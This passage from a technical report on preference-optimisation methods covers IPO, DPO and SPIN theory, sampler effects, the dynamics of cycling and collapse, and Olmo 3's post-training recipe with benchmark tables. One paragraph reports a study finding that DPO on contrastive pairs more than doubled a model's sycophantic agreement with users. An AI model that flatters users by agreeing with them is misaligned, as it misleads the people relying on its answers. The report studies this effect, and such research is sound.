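IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, a margin within the variation between runs, so mixing in the reference model had no measurable benefit. IPO's lead over DPO was larger than that variation, whereas in the offline comparisons neither method consistently produced better answers.

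The results against plain reinforcement learning are less reliable because the team chose checkpoints for the other methods by their win rate against one fixed reinforcement-learning model, but chose that model with an earlier, different test. Beating five other methods also doesn't establish that IPO came closer to the equilibrium, though the team takes it as a sign of that. A policy near the equilibrium would have to hold up against every possible opponent. The experiment covers one task and one small model.

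### What the sampler changes

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues (a different team from SPIN's) study how IPO's solution depends on the sampler. They prove that no single sampler always puts a majority winner first, but that for any set of preferences with a majority winner, some sampler does. In the example above, A comes first whenever C makes up less than 2% of the draws. Finding such a sampler requires some knowledge of the preferences, and they leave methods for estimating them to future work.

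Getting the whole order right is harder. Even when the majority ranks the responses consistently, sometimes no sampler makes IPO reproduce that ranking. Every sampler works if, for any three responses in the ranking, raters also choose the highest over the lowest at least as often as they choose the highest over the middle or the middle over the lowest. The paper calls this condition *strong transitivity*, and Bradley-Terry preferences always meet it.

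Even when the sampler doesn't change how the policy ranks responses, it affects how concentrated the policy becomes. As noted earlier, IPO's gap between two good responses shrinks when most sampled responses are poor. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when a few good responses are much better than a large number of bad ones, sampling the good ones more often widens the gaps between them. A policy samples good responses more often as it improves, so the same β allows a more extreme policy online than offline.

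### When repeated rounds circle or collapse

Chen and colleagues also follow what happens over many rounds if each round reaches IPO's exact solution. In this report's notation, the update is

π_next ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) · exp(w_t/β).

The number α sets how far the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). The win rates w_t are measured against a sampler that draws a share λ of its responses from the latest policy and the rest from a fixed source.

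**Cyclic preferences can make the policy circle.** Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.5 + a, and the reference is uniform. The equilibrium is also uniform, but the policy moves away from it if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With 90% preferences (a = 0.4), a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, this happens when β is below about 0.23. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for A, B and C puts 96% on A after four rounds, 97% on C after five and 98% on B after six. Each new favourite is the best reply to the previous one. With 60% preferences and the same settings, training is stable near the equilibrium.

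Convergence is guaranteed for any preferences if β is large enough, the reference follows the policy loosely enough and enough samples come from the fixed source. For the 90% cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1, the guarantee applies when β is above about 0.35. If the reference is fixed, small steps towards each round's solution also converge near this equilibrium. Online IPO can therefore avoid the cycling that complete rounds produce, because it updates after every batch.

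**Consistent preferences can make the policy collapse onto one response.** Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, there are no other responses, and β = 0.1. With a fixed uniform reference, IPO gives A a probability of 73% in every round. If the latest policy replaces the reference after each round, the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B grows by 1 per round, and A reaches 99% after five rounds even though no rater's opinion has changed. Chen and colleagues prove that under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity, fully replacing the reference each round eventually puts all the probability on the top response. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close to it when β is small.

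To test the theory, they built preferences among four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair, they picked one attribute at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a smaller β, more on-policy sampling or a reference that followed the policy more closely made the policy swing more in the cyclic cases and become more concentrated in the transitive ones.

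The simulations confirm the mathematics but involved no language model. Comparing different pairs on different attributes makes cycles more likely, so the count doesn't show how common cycles are among real raters. Language-model training usually stops well short of each round's exact solution, which slows both effects. The results are most useful as a warning against replacing the reference too freely. The paper reports similar behaviour for DPO.

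### DPO in published training recipes

Few developers publish enough to show what each stage of training contributes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. The "Think" versions reason at length before answering, and the "Instruct" versions answer directly.

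Post-training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs check the answers. Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute, used the same sequence. In both, DPO comes before reinforcement learning instead of replacing it.

#### Pairs without a rater

For each of the Think models' 200,000 preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No individual answers were judged. The method, called *delta learning*, relies more on the difference in quality between the two responses than on the quality of either.

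The argument from Bayes' rule in the section on SPIN helps to explain why this can work. Applied to these pairs, it makes DPO's ideal policy proportional to

π_ref · (p_32B/p_0.6B)^(1/β),

where the two probabilities are those the Qwen models give the response. DPO therefore doesn't train the policy to imitate the larger model. It favours whatever is more typical of the larger model than of the smaller one.

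The experiments fit this account, because the preferred responses were no longer worth imitating but were still useful when contrasted with the rejected ones. A 7B development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before the DPO stage. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

For the Instruct models, the team added pairs judged by GPT-4.1. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the final mix had 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The first GPT-judged pairs brought no improvement. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that most of the models writing the responses were too good, which left little contrast within each pair. They then included responses from weaker models in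 every set of candidates and used the worst response as the rejected one.

This way of building pairs rewards any consistent difference between the strong and weak models, including unwanted ones. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the Instruct team removed chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports another side effect. The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

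Ettinger and colleagues trained for one epoch and tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate, because adding more pairs could lower performance.

#### What reinforcement learning adds

The table shows scores for the 32B models after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests precise instruction following. Olmo 3.1 Think is Olmo 3 Think with reinforcement learning extended from 750 to 2,300 steps.

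| Model and test | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Think, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Think, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Think, AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | n/a |
| Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | n/a |
| Instruct, IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | n/a |
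| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | n/a |

DPO produced most of the gain in programming and all of the lasting gain in chat. Reinforcement learning contributed more than DPO to instruction following in the Think model and to mathematics in the Instruct model, where programs can check the answers. It also reversed some or all of DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

A separate experiment with the 7B Think model tested whether DPO was needed. The average on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead, and 74.1 after adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning. These averages come from single evaluation runs, but they suggest that each stage adds something the other doesn't.

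One reason may be that DPO widens the set of problems the model can solve. After DPO, the 7B model was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct samples to reward.

DPO avoids generating responses during training, which took most of the computing in the later stage. For the 32B Think model, generating responses took about five times as much computing as updating the policy, and for the 7B model about 14 times. In one representative run, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, the starting point for DPO, IPO and SPIN, from this stage to let the policy move further. They describe this choice as common and saw no over-optimisation or instability as a result.

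#### How far one recipe generalises

Zhao and colleagues observe in their April 2026 survey that recent systems increasingly combine offline supervision, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning. Not every open recipe uses all three. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent reasoning-model projects left out preference tuning. OpenThoughts3 and S1 used only supervised fine-tuning, while SmolLM3 added DPO but not reinforcement learning.

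Neither Olmo 3 nor Tülu 3 has a training stage that uses IPO or SPIN. This is weak evidence about commercial models, whose developers may release the finished weights without the training data, or no weights at all. Without their recipes, outsiders can't tell how many of the strongest models use DPO, where their preference pairs come from, or whether any were trained with IPO or SPIN.
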